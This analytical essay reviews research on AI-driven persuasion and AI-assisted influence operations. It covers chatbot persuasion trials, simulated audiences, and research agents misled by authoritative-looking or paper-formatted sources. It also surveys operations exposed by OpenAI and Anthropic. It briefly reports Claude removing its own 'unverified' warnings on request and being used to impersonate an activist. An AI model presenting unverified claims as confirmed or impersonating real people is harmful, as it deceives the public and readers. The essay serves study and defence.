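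It would be easy to read this as evidence that repetition doesn't work, but the experiment did not control how often anyone met the argument. Somebody who used the chatbot for recipes and homework might never have raised economic policy. The average effect depends on both exposure and persuasion:

average effect = share of people exposed × average effect on those people.

An average shift of 0.034 standard deviations could arise in two ways. If, for illustration, the topic came up for one person in ten and those people moved by 0.34, the covert arguments would have worked about as well as the open conversation. Covert persuasion would then be powerful but rarely have an opportunity. If the topic came up for everyone and each person moved by 0.034, covert persuasion would hardly work at all.

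Openness probably does not explain why the open conversation succeeded. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive purpose and its instructions reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues tested, by at least 2 points on each. If anything, openness should have made the conversation less persuasive. The conversation more likely succeeded because it kept people on the topic and because everyone in that condition had it. It also came at the end of the study, so its effect had less time to fade.

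The experiment measures the effect of a persistent persuader that waits for an opening, so it does not test the illusory truth effect either. Velez and colleagues measured attitudes to a policy, and someone can come to believe a claim about a policy's costs without changing their mind about the policy. The chatbot also presumably composed a new argument each time, so people may never have met the same claim twice.

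Evidence on illusory truth in AI-written messages is therefore missing. In a simple experiment, some readers would see one sentence about the disinfectant five times, others would see five rewordings of it by a language model, and a third group would see it once. All of them would later rate how true the claim is, alongside new claims. If fluency depends on the exact words, rewording should weaken the effect, and an operation that varies its text to avoid duplicate filters would lose some of the benefit of repetition. If familiarity with the meaning is enough, the operation would lose little.

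Both conditions that Velez and colleagues tested differ somewhat from an influence operation on social media. A chatbot has to wait for its user to mention the topic, whereas the agent in the water story searched for somebody who had already raised it, which would remove much of the problem of rare exposure. But Dana could ignore a stranger's reply more easily than an answer she had asked for.

### Readers played by language models

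Experiments on people are slow, and secretly running bots in real communities, as in the Zurich episode, is unethical. Some researchers have therefore used language models to play both the bots and the audience, which lets them repeat a whole campaign while changing only the cue.

Burmester's (2026) master's thesis, *Influencing Belief in LLM-Based Agent Networks*, describes a simulated network resembling Twitter. A separate program, the persuasion judge, determined how far each message moved a simulated user's opinion. Burmester trained it on 46,846 discussions from r/ChangeMyView, using the deltas that users award as evidence that somebody had changed their mind. The simulations covered vaccination rules and the phasing out of fossil fuels. The bots used one of four styles: imitating scientific authority, making emotional and moral appeals, telling populist stories, or repeating factual-sounding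 claims.

In Burmester's simulations, bots that imitated scientific authority changed opinions fastest and furthest, while emotional bots did worse than the control runs. Style mainly affected how quickly opinions moved early on. Burmester could run each simulation only a few times, so some of the differences between styles may be due to chance.

The ranking may also reflect the judge's training data. People go to r/ChangeMyView to hear arguments, and they may reward careful reasoning and citations more than people elsewhere would. A judge trained on their choices will tend to favour that style. It is also unclear whether past deltas are a good guide to what persuades, since the model with extra training on delta-winning comments did worst in the Zurich experiment.

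The repetition condition has a different problem. Familiarity can make a claim easier for a person to process, but presumably not for the judge, because it estimates the effect of individual messages. The simulation could show that more messages produce more change, but it probably couldn't produce an illusory truth effect unless someone built one in.

In *Green Bots versus Red Bots*, Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (2026) compared political characters played by language models with data on humans, and ran 1,080 structured dialogues to test different styles of persuasion. The characters matched the broad differences between parties, but they varied too little within each party, reproduced stereotypes and changed their beliefs more than people do.

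Both faults matter for research on cues. If simulated readers are too easy to persuade, the size of any effect will be wrong, though the ranking of cues might still be right. If they are too alike, the ranking could be wrong too. In the Missouri experiment, a source's expertise mattered much more to students with no stake in the proposal than to those with one. A simulation in which nearly everyone has the same stake could therefore make authority look strong or weak, depending on how the researchers described the characters.

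Burmester's result is a reason to test scientific-sounding messages on people, but it provides little evidence about whether they would work. The human experiments described above found no advantage for an expert label or an authoritative manner, though neither experiment tested the pseudo-scientific style that did best in the simulation.

### AI agents as the audience

Influence operations can also target language models. People now use AI agents to search the web and summarise what they find, so an operation could reach people by misleading their agents. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, calls this synthetic social engineering, meaning deliberate deception that exploits an AI agent's responses to social cues to divert it from its authorised task.

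Authority cues do seem to work on AI research agents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) gave misleading material to agents built from six combinations of software and language model. On average, the agents adopted the false conclusion in 61.0% of cases when the source had high authority, 57.7% when it had medium authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. In all six combinations, they adopted it less often from low-authority sources than from high-authority ones.

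Format made an even bigger difference. The agents adopted 61.0% of false conclusions from material that looked like an academic paper, 53.0% from blogs, 44.0% from news articles and 37.5% from social media posts. Blogs did better than news articles, which suggests that the agents were responding to something besides an institution's reputation. Longer or more detailed formats may have looked better supported. In the water story, the filter seller might therefore do better to publish a fake toxicology paper for Dana's AI assistant to find than to send her forty posts.

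*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared how a group's claimed expertise and its size affect language models' answers. Larger groups had more influence, but the expert label mattered more. The paper suggests that models have learned to treat expert opinion as strong evidence, or to defer when a prompt implies that they should. The desire to fit in, which affects people, can't explain the result because models have no reputation to protect.

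Deferring to experts is often sensible, so a model that changes its answer hasn't necessarily made a mistake. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) therefore compares dissent from a labelled source with the same dissent from an anonymous one, with the evidence held fixed, and checks whether the extra answer changes seen with the labelled source correct errors or introduce them. It also cites a finding by Mammen and colleagues that misleading endorsements do more damage when the endorser appears more expert.

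Boots tested apparent agreement more cleanly than Lu and colleagues did. An AI agent had to prepare a short brief about an event or the availability of a resource. It received three reports making the same false claim, all based on one unsupported source. Three publishers issued the reports in one condition, and a single publisher issued all three in another. The agent could see where the reports came from.

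Agents wrongly treated the claim as verified in 47 of 60 cases with three publishers (78.3%) and in 45 of 60 with one (75.0%). The difference of 3.3 percentage points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 0 to 8.3). Boots did not find that additional publishers make a claim more convincing, but stresses that this does not show that agents resist social pressure.

One reason is that the agents accepted the false claim in every event brief even with a single publisher, so adding publishers couldn't raise the acceptance rate. Only the resource briefs left room for an effect, and there the rate rose from 50.0% (15 of 30 cases) to 56.7% (17 of 30). If the whole difference comes from those briefs, the upper end of the interval for them alone is about 17 points, which would be a sizeable effect. Boots also used only Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and larger models might check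 sources better or respond differently to multiple publishers.

Every condition used the same number of reports, so the experiment can't measure the effect of repetition. Boots would have needed a condition in which the agent saw the claim only once. Showing the agent one report three times gave the same 75.0% as showing it three different reports from one publisher. The misleading material also contained authority cues, but Boots did not vary them separately.

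Another part of the study suggests why repeated claims can be hard to remove. Boots set up networks of twelve agents that passed reports to one another, then sent every agent a correction. When the correction named only the original source, 14.4% of the agents' decisions remained invalid. When it also listed the later reports that relied on that source, 8.1% remained invalid, and agents fixed 36 of 63 faulty reports instead of 16. Boots thinks the list probably showed agents which reports to stop trusting, but notes that the longer corrections may have helped by giving more relevant instructions.

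## Experiments on what makes AI persuasion work

In most of the largest experiments on AI persuasion, language models changed people's attitudes more when they supplied more factual-sounding claims. This suggests that mental shortcuts are not the main reason they persuade. If models persuade mainly by giving people reasons, then fake credentials, repetition and emotional wording may add little to a language-model agent's persuasiveness.

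### Facts against seven other approaches

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that tried to change their mind. They could stop after two exchanges, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and took nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

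The experimenters gave each model one of eight instructions at random. One said only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told the model to:

- present facts and evidence
- tell stories
- show that other people agree
- appeal to the person's moral values
- ask about the person's views and listen before arguing
- argue in the style of a parliamentary debate
- choose freely among all these approaches.

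Facts and evidence worked best, shifting attitudes by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Stories and the agreement of others were less effective, as the next best approach beat the plain instruction by only 1.4 points. Moral appeals and listening first did worse than the plain instruction.

The researchers then had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in each conversation, a number they call its information density. It found 466,769 claims in total, and its counts correlated with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.87). Instructions that produced more claims also produced larger shifts in opinion, by about 0.30 points per extra claim. Information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and 75% among models with their developers' own training.

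The 44% concerns differences between experimental conditions, such as one model and instruction against another. It says nothing about why one person in a condition moved further than the next. Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well three statistical models predicted people's final attitudes, so the share is presumably

(fit with claims − fit without claims) ÷ (best achievable fit − fit without claims).

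The predicted number of claims therefore accounted for less than half of the explainable variation. The experimenters also randomised the instructions, not the claims. Telling a model to use evidence probably also changes its tone, its level of detail and the sources it names, any of which could be persuasive.

### Training, personalisation and accuracy

Operators can also train a model to persuade. In the method that worked best, a second model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for open-source models and 0.6 for models that their developers had already trained heavily. It raised a small version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the much larger GPT-4o. Training a model to imitate successful conversations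 had no detectable benefit, much as in the Zurich experiment.

The researchers present the gain from choosing among drafts as further evidence that information density aids persuasion, because the chosen replies contained more claims. But the increase was only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that predicts a gain of about 0.35 points, far less than the 2.3 points they observed. Unless the first few claims count for much more than later ones, the selection must have favoured something else that persuades people, and what that was is unclear from the experiment.

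Personalisation had little effect. Giving the model a participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, politics and other details, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one point. This suggests that an agent would gain little from studying Dana's profile before writing to her. It doesn't show that answering her objections is useless, because even a model without this information could respond to what people wrote during the chat.

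Claims became less accurate as persuasion improved. Fact-checking software rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate under the instruction to use facts and 78% under the other instructions. In the conditions identified as most persuasive by a statistical model, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% overall.

False claims may be a by-product of making many claims quickly. When the experimenters told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. But this was a weak test, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An operator who can invent a toxicology study might gain much more from fabrication on a topic with little real evidence.

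### Debaters and canvassers

If people are persuaded by the amount of information, a model has an advantage over a human, who has to look things up and type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 6,923 participants who weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

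| Human persuaders | Attitude shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then wrote longer messages with more claims, but their improvement was not statistically significant.

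The most informative condition limited the AI to about the length and speed of a debater's messages. It normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly. Under these limits, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by 7.

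Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive impact very well (R² = 0.89, where 1 is perfect prediction). Confident wording did not explain why the AI was more persuasive than people. The AI hedged less but also used fewer emphatic words, and its lead remained after adjusting for both.

The number of claims still doesn't explain all the results. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of only about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Perhaps the debaters chose better claims or fitted them to the discussion more skilfully. The slowdown also changed the length and timing of messages, so it can't isolate the effect of making fewer claims.

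These experiments also cannot show that facts beat other approaches for an AI, because every AI in the attitude experiments was told to use information. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or listening did about as well as those who relied on facts.

### When asking for facts didn't help

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on seven models and got a different result. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered two American issues, a higher minimum wage and lower college fees for immigrants without legal status.

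Conversations with the models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did. On college fees, a conversation raised support by 20 percentage points and a video advertisement by 14. On the minimum wage, the figures were 14 and 6, although the 6 comes from an earlier study because a technical fault left the video blank. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation contained over 600 words from the chatbot. People therefore spent much more time on the conversations, and campaigns usually struggle to get that much of people's time.

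The instruction to use facts made no overall difference. The table shows how far the newer models in the second experiment moved people towards their side.

| Model | Plain instruction (points) | Instruction to use facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The estimates for Claude, Grok and Gemini are too uncertain to show whether the instruction helped or hurt. The drop for GPT is more convincing because GPT-4.1 also did worse with the instruction in the first experiment (12.7 points with it and 17.1 without).

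Chen and colleagues then had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Using more sources, evidence and numbers was not associated with attitude change. Suggesting an action, such as phoning a politician, had the strongest positive association. These ratings can't show which strategies work, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest phoning a politician to someone who is already being persuaded, and to cite evidence to someone who keeps objecting. The randomised comparison of instructions is better evidence, and it suggests that telling a model to use facts is not a reliable way to make every model more persuasive.

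### Changing minds and getting signatures

People who run influence operations may want their audience to act as well as agree. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear weapons and child poverty. Its two experiments collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 people. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page.

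A conversation raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. People in the first experiment also gave about 8p more of their study bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

In the first experiment, the instruction to give information about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but it was no better than the others at getting signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies for getting people to sign. A mixture of all the strategies came first, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan when and how they would act. Facts about the issue came last, at 16.2.

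The paper reports that effects on attitudes and on signing were uncorrelated (r = 0.05 across 15 conditions and 0.18 across eight strategies). With so few data points, a fairly strong relationship is still possible (the approximate 95% confidence intervals are −0.47 to 0.55 and −0.60 to 0.79). The evidence about learning is more convincing. Conditions in which people said they had learned more had larger effects on attitudes (r = 0.87 and 0.85), but not on signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

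One reason may be that the two effects occurred mostly in different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. If Dana already distrusts the new disinfectant, an agent seeking her signature may do better to ask when she will sign than to send another study. Every strategy, including emotional appeals, increased signing, and the differences between strategies were modest.

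The debater experiments also included a test with real donations, in which people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised 14.7p more per person than professional canvassers who had worked for a firm that once raised funds for the charity. The AI was instructed to explain what a donation achieves, so information may still be useful for changing behaviour. Its effect may depend on whether it describes the problem or what acting would achieve.

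### Does information density rule out shortcuts?

The case against the shortcut account runs roughly as follows:

- Language models change attitudes mainly by supplying many factual claims.
- The claims work because people weigh them as reasons.
- What persuades people in these experiments also persuades them on social media.
- Therefore, language-model agents don't need authority, repetition or emotion to change minds.

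There is good evidence that facts matter for changing attitudes, despite Chen and colleagues' results. In the conspiracy experiments, models were much less persuasive when they were banned from using facts. Chen and colleagues object that the ban may make a model worse at conversation generally, and *Just the Facts* acknowledges that it removed sources and precision along with facts. But banning facts and instructing a model to add them are different manipulations, and in most of the models tested, the results of both suggest that information contributes to persuasion.

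The evidence that making more claims increases persuasion is weaker. When *Just the Facts* told its chatbot to be brief, the chatbot wrote half as many words and made 17.7 claims per conversation instead of 26.2. At 0.30 points per claim, the brief replies should have reduced belief by about 2.6 points less than the longer ones. Instead, they reduced it by an estimated 2.7 points more, and the 95% credible interval excludes their being more than 1.5 points less effective. The comparison is rough because the two projects counted claims differently and measured different beliefs. It still suggests that a few suitable facts can produce most of the effect, at least for conspiracy theories.

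It is much less certain that people weigh the claims as reasons, because a large number of claims can itself be a cue. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe an experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be relying on shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Dana might be unable to judge any of nine facts about the disinfectant but still conclude that someone who can list them must know the subject. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether each claim adds a little, more claims make it likelier that one suits the reader, or the number serves as a shortcut.

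The measures of information and authority also overlap. "A study in a toxicology journal found more headaches" is both a checkable claim and an appeal to an outside source. A message full of such sentences would score highly for both information density and external authority under the rules that Jaidka and Ahmed applied to the Reddit comments. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell more when the chatbot relied on factual rebuttal and when it relied on sources and experts, and the two associations were too close to tell apart. Stories, rapport and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. If anything, these results are more consistent with an effect of authority cues than of emotional ones.

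People in the debater experiments were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up (r = 0.05). So even when people are persuaded by information, we can't assume that the information is true. This doesn't prove that they were using shortcuts, since false figures could have misled careful readers too, as in the Missouri experiment.

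Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied questions with known answers, on subjects such as physics and probability. People who never learned the right answers gave in 48% of the time to an AI that was always wrong, compared with 38% for one that was always right. A conversation with the AI persuaded more people than a bare statement of its answer, so the AI's apparent authority cannot fully explain the effect. It also seems unlikely that everyone was simply following the better argument, because people who enjoy thinking hard resisted best and flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success.

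Trust in the source seems to play a smaller part. *Just the Facts* pooled three experiments with 2,594 people and found that each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with about 2.1 points more belief change. Even people with fairly low trust changed their beliefs by 10.7 points. The paper also cites a study in which belief change was about the same whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. This is evidence against special deference to AI, but deference to expertise could still have contributed, since both groups thought they were talking to something knowledgeable.

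Knowing the sender's motive can also affect how persuasive a message is. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the rate in the 2025 experiments, yet disclosing its purpose still made it less persuasive. Readers who can't check the claims have a sensible reason to discount them once they learn that the sender wants to persuade. The result shows that people consider more than the claims themselves, but it doesn't show that they do so carelessly.

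### Separating reasons from their number

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding facts that don't support the conclusion. Each reader would see one of three messages of equal length about the disinfectant, all from an account with no stated profession. The added facts would be true, technical and relevant only at first glance, such as the diameter of the water mains.

| Message | Predicted shift if readers weigh reasons | Predicted shift if the number impresses them |
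|---|---|---|
| Three relevant claims | Small | Small |
| Nine relevant claims | Larger | Larger |
| Three relevant claims and six irrelevant facts | Small | About as large as with nine relevant claims |

Half the readers would have time to study the message, and the rest would see it in a simulated feed while doing something else. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that the irrelevant facts would persuade mainly the distracted readers. The experimenters could also vary the strength of the relevant claims, as Petty and colleagues did in Missouri, to check that attentive readers were weighing the content.

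Another group could get only the claim most likely to convince each reader, based on what that reader had written beforehand. If one well-chosen claim did as well as nine, the advantage of a long list would be that it is more likely to contain the right claim. *Just the Facts* similarly calls for experiments that vary the amount, selection, sourcing and personalisation of evidence in combination.

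### Paid attention and short-term trials

Even if such an experiment showed that people weigh the reasons, the result might not apply to social media. People in these studies agreed to take part, were paid and spent several minutes on one topic. Most dual-process theories expect arguments to outweigh cues under those conditions, so cues could still work well on somebody half reading a feed, even though facts succeeded there.

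In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also found conversations 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by GPT-4o, and 52% more persuasive than one by GPT-4.5. The single messages had roughly two thirds of the conversations' effect. In *Just the Facts*, one message tailored to the person's belief had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%). A good post could therefore have much of a conversation's effect, if people read it.

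Getting people to read a long reply may be the hard part, much as the chatbot in the eight-week experiment could make its case only when its topic came up. If a reply moves those who finish it by 7 points, but only one in a hundred people who see it finish it, the average shift is 0.07 points. If adding "as a nurse" doubled the number who finished, the average would rise to 0.14 points, even if the title made the argument no more convincing. Like the classroom experiments, these studies can't detect an effect on how many people finish reading.

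The communication scholars Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that such trials also leave out too much of how persuasion works. In their view, the trials treat persuasion as a message acting on an individual and measure little except a quick change in attitude. How people respond may depend on what they think an AI is and whose interests they think it serves. Researchers who don't measure these beliefs could mistake deference to a machine for the effect of a good argument.

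Wardle and colleagues studied transcripts from the original conspiracy chatbot experiments. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive for trusting official sources, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised trials are good for detecting an effect, but want researchers to add interviews, close reading of transcripts and longer studies to find out how it arises.

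This criticism doesn't undermine the comparisons between instructions. Random assignment spreads people's ideas about AI evenly across the groups, so those ideas can't explain why facts did better than moral appeals on average. They could still explain why facts worked at all, since someone who imagines an AI has read everything might accept claims from it that they would question from a stranger.

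The complaint that studies measure only short-term effects is partly out of date. In the 2025 experiments, about 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable, and neither was the AI's effect on donations about four and a half months later. Petty and Cacioppo expected opinions formed from cues to fade faster than those formed by careful thought, so the AI's small lasting effect gives some support to the idea that people had considered its arguments. But most of the effect had faded, and the estimates are too imprecise to show whether it faded more slowly than that of human persuaders.

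## Influence operations that have used language models

People who run influence operations, unlike experimenters, have to find their own readers. The operations exposed so far suggest that this is often harder than writing the messages.

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes one of the earliest known cases, the fox8 botnet. Its 1,140 Twitter accounts seemed to use ChatGPT to write posts, many of them promoting cryptocurrency websites. *Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a Russian-linked site that posed as an American news outlet, before and after it adopted AI tools. Afterwards the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the older ones.

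In May 2024 OpenAI exposed five operations that had used its models. None scored above 2 out of 6 on the Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*. Ben Nimmo, who devised the scale, was by then investigating such operations for OpenAI. He said in a story carried by the broadcaster KQED that AI did not solve the operators' main problem, distribution. Some of the operations exposed in 2026 seem to have tried to solve it by appearing respectable enough for others to publish their material.

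### Invented institutes and journalists

The agents in the Zurich experiment usually borrowed authority by citing a source. Several of the 2026 operations created the source as well.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that people using ChatGPT from Russia had been promoting the International Burke Institute, which describes itself as an expert community based in Israel. The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts, and it ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One article on migration was attributed to an Australian professor of food science, perhaps because one of its real authors has a similar name.

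At least three of the listed experts have worked at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, and none of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (2026). Fortune (2026) found others who had died before the institute existed. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank. People in Israel may have represented it at conferences, but OpenAI could not tell how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

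OpenAI found that its models had not written the articles on the institute's site. The operators built the institute's authority largely by copying real scholarship, and used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts and replies that sent people to the site. The Council's article therefore overstates the model's part when it says that the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute.

In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two more operations. OpenAI named the Russian one Dark Clark, after Mia Clark, the invented manager of the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. According to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, the centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research by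 local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. A sceptical reader who checked one of these articles might have found nothing wrong with it.

The same operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima, posing as the regional education authority and telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian outlet reported one such event. A Polish news story about it then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

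If a school held the event because of the email, this is unusually direct evidence that an authority cue changed what people did outside a laboratory. But a school that follows an official-looking instruction is obeying the body that supervises it, which is different from believing a claim because an expert made it. How much the emails achieved is also somewhat uncertain, because the operators sometimes took credit in their reports for events they had nothing to do with.

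Language models played a fairly small part here too. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. In *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, Antoniuk (2026) reports that some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

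The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, relied more on model-assisted writing. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and pitched them to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of these articles in about a dozen outlets. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, published at least 21 by four of the invented authors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce such convincing English a few years earlier. One of the invented authors also posted without needing an editor's approval, in the community section of the American political site Daily Kos, where anyone can publish.

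In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic described nine operations that had used its Claude models. Some of these also borrowed the authority of real institutions. Iranian state-aligned users attributed false claims to American research organisations such as RAND and Brookings. An operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates used a real human rights organisation's identity and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. Anthropic's list of trends refers to ghost-written testimony delivered in a live session, but its detailed account of the case says Anthropic could not confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

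Expert labels made no difference in the survey experiment on policy messages, but an invented institute may still help a campaign, because the first people it has to convince are often editors or officials. The seller of water filters could set up a "Centre for Safe Water" and offer its report to the local newspaper. If the paper ran a story on the report, Dana would read the claim about the disinfectant in a publication she already trusted and might never look up the centre.

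### One story, many outlets

A scripted bot that posts the same sentence forty times is easy to recognise as one source. With a language model, an operator can reword one story with little effort and publish the versions through outlets that appear unrelated.

The largest network of this kind in Anthropic's report had about 70 invented news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other accounts posted comments. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and concluded that the agency sold its services to clients with different politics. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists. Claude wrote some of the articles from scratch and rewrote others from real news, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. On 11 September 2025, the sites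 published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of one another.

The illusory truth effect requires a reader to meet the same claim more than once, and it is unclear how often that happened. The network adjusted its articles for readers in different regions, so many people might have seen only one version. But the operators also designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, so somebody who searched for a claim to check it could have found several sites that appeared to agree. The New Jersey experiment on repeated comments suggests that making sources appear independent may help an operator more than increasing the number of copies.

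In another case, Anthropic found that a technology company in Istanbul was selling an election platform aimed at Malaysia. The platform combined about 1,000 fake X accounts with an invented news site, Malaysia Pulse. It used census and electoral data to find divisive issues of race, religion and royalty in each of the country's 222 constituencies. Malaysia Pulse rewrote real Malaysian reporting and published it under invented names, and carried articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned media without saying where they came from.

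The platform also offered to make people look popular. One request was for a million artificial views on a politician's account. The platform's records showed figures in the millions for another account, but Anthropic could not verify them, and a company that sells influence has good reason to show its clients large numbers.

Russian state media used a version of the same technique with real outlets. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to turn Moldovan and Romanian news into Russian-language articles. These appeared on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and in the news agency RIA Novosti, and a network of other outlets repeated the stories so that they seemed independently confirmed. The former editor also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 2025.

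False confirmation of this kind is a particular problem for careful readers. Someone who distrusts a single report and sensibly looks for a second would find one that seems to confirm the first.

In a case tied to Russian state media, Claude flagged several claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. Researchers would probably miss this kind of false confidence with the rules they have used to count authority claims.

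In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French stories for Radio Lengo Songo, which presented them as the work of local journalists. The station broadcast them daily, and other local outlets carried them. Listeners may have heard the same message repeatedly from sources they took to be separate, so this is a more likely example of the illusory truth effect than the 70 websites. Nobody seems to have tested what the listeners believed.

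### Emotion, ordinary people and a familiar voice

Few of these cases contain evidence about emotional wording. The clearest example is a fake-news operation that one person ran from a rural district of Bangladesh in support of the Awami League, a party that had lost power in 2024. In notes that Anthropic quotes, the operator wanted content that was "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers to understand. Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali, which the operator intended for video livestreams aimed at rural party supporters with limited literacy. Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved.

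The choice of audience fits the elaboration likelihood model, because these viewers were probably less able to check the stories. However, they already supported the party, so angry stories about its opponents might have strengthened their loyalty without changing many minds. The Russian posts of 2016 had the same limitation.

Emotional language could be more common than this single case suggests. The companies describe who the operators pretended to be in far more detail than how they worded their messages, and they don't count cues in samples of text, which Jaidka and Ahmed did for the Reddit comments.

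Other operators pretended to be ordinary members of the public. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who generated posts criticising American data centres while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. In Kenya, one person had Claude write batches of exactly 50 tweets that were meant to look like spontaneous comments. Many praised a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. The operator had already decided on the message and used Claude to write many versions of it that sounded natural.

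These posts resemble the Zurich agents' personal stories, but their appeal lies in how many people seem to agree. A single Kenyan tweet gives readers little reason to trust its author, but fifty may suggest that the public is grateful to the minister, if readers see more than a few and don't notice how alike they are.

In the case most like the account that wrote to Dana, the operators impersonated a real activist. Anthropic links the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an opposition movement in exile. The operators had Claude imitate the activist's writing style and hold live political conversations on Telegram with the activist's contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The impersonation accounts also sent a fabricated news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

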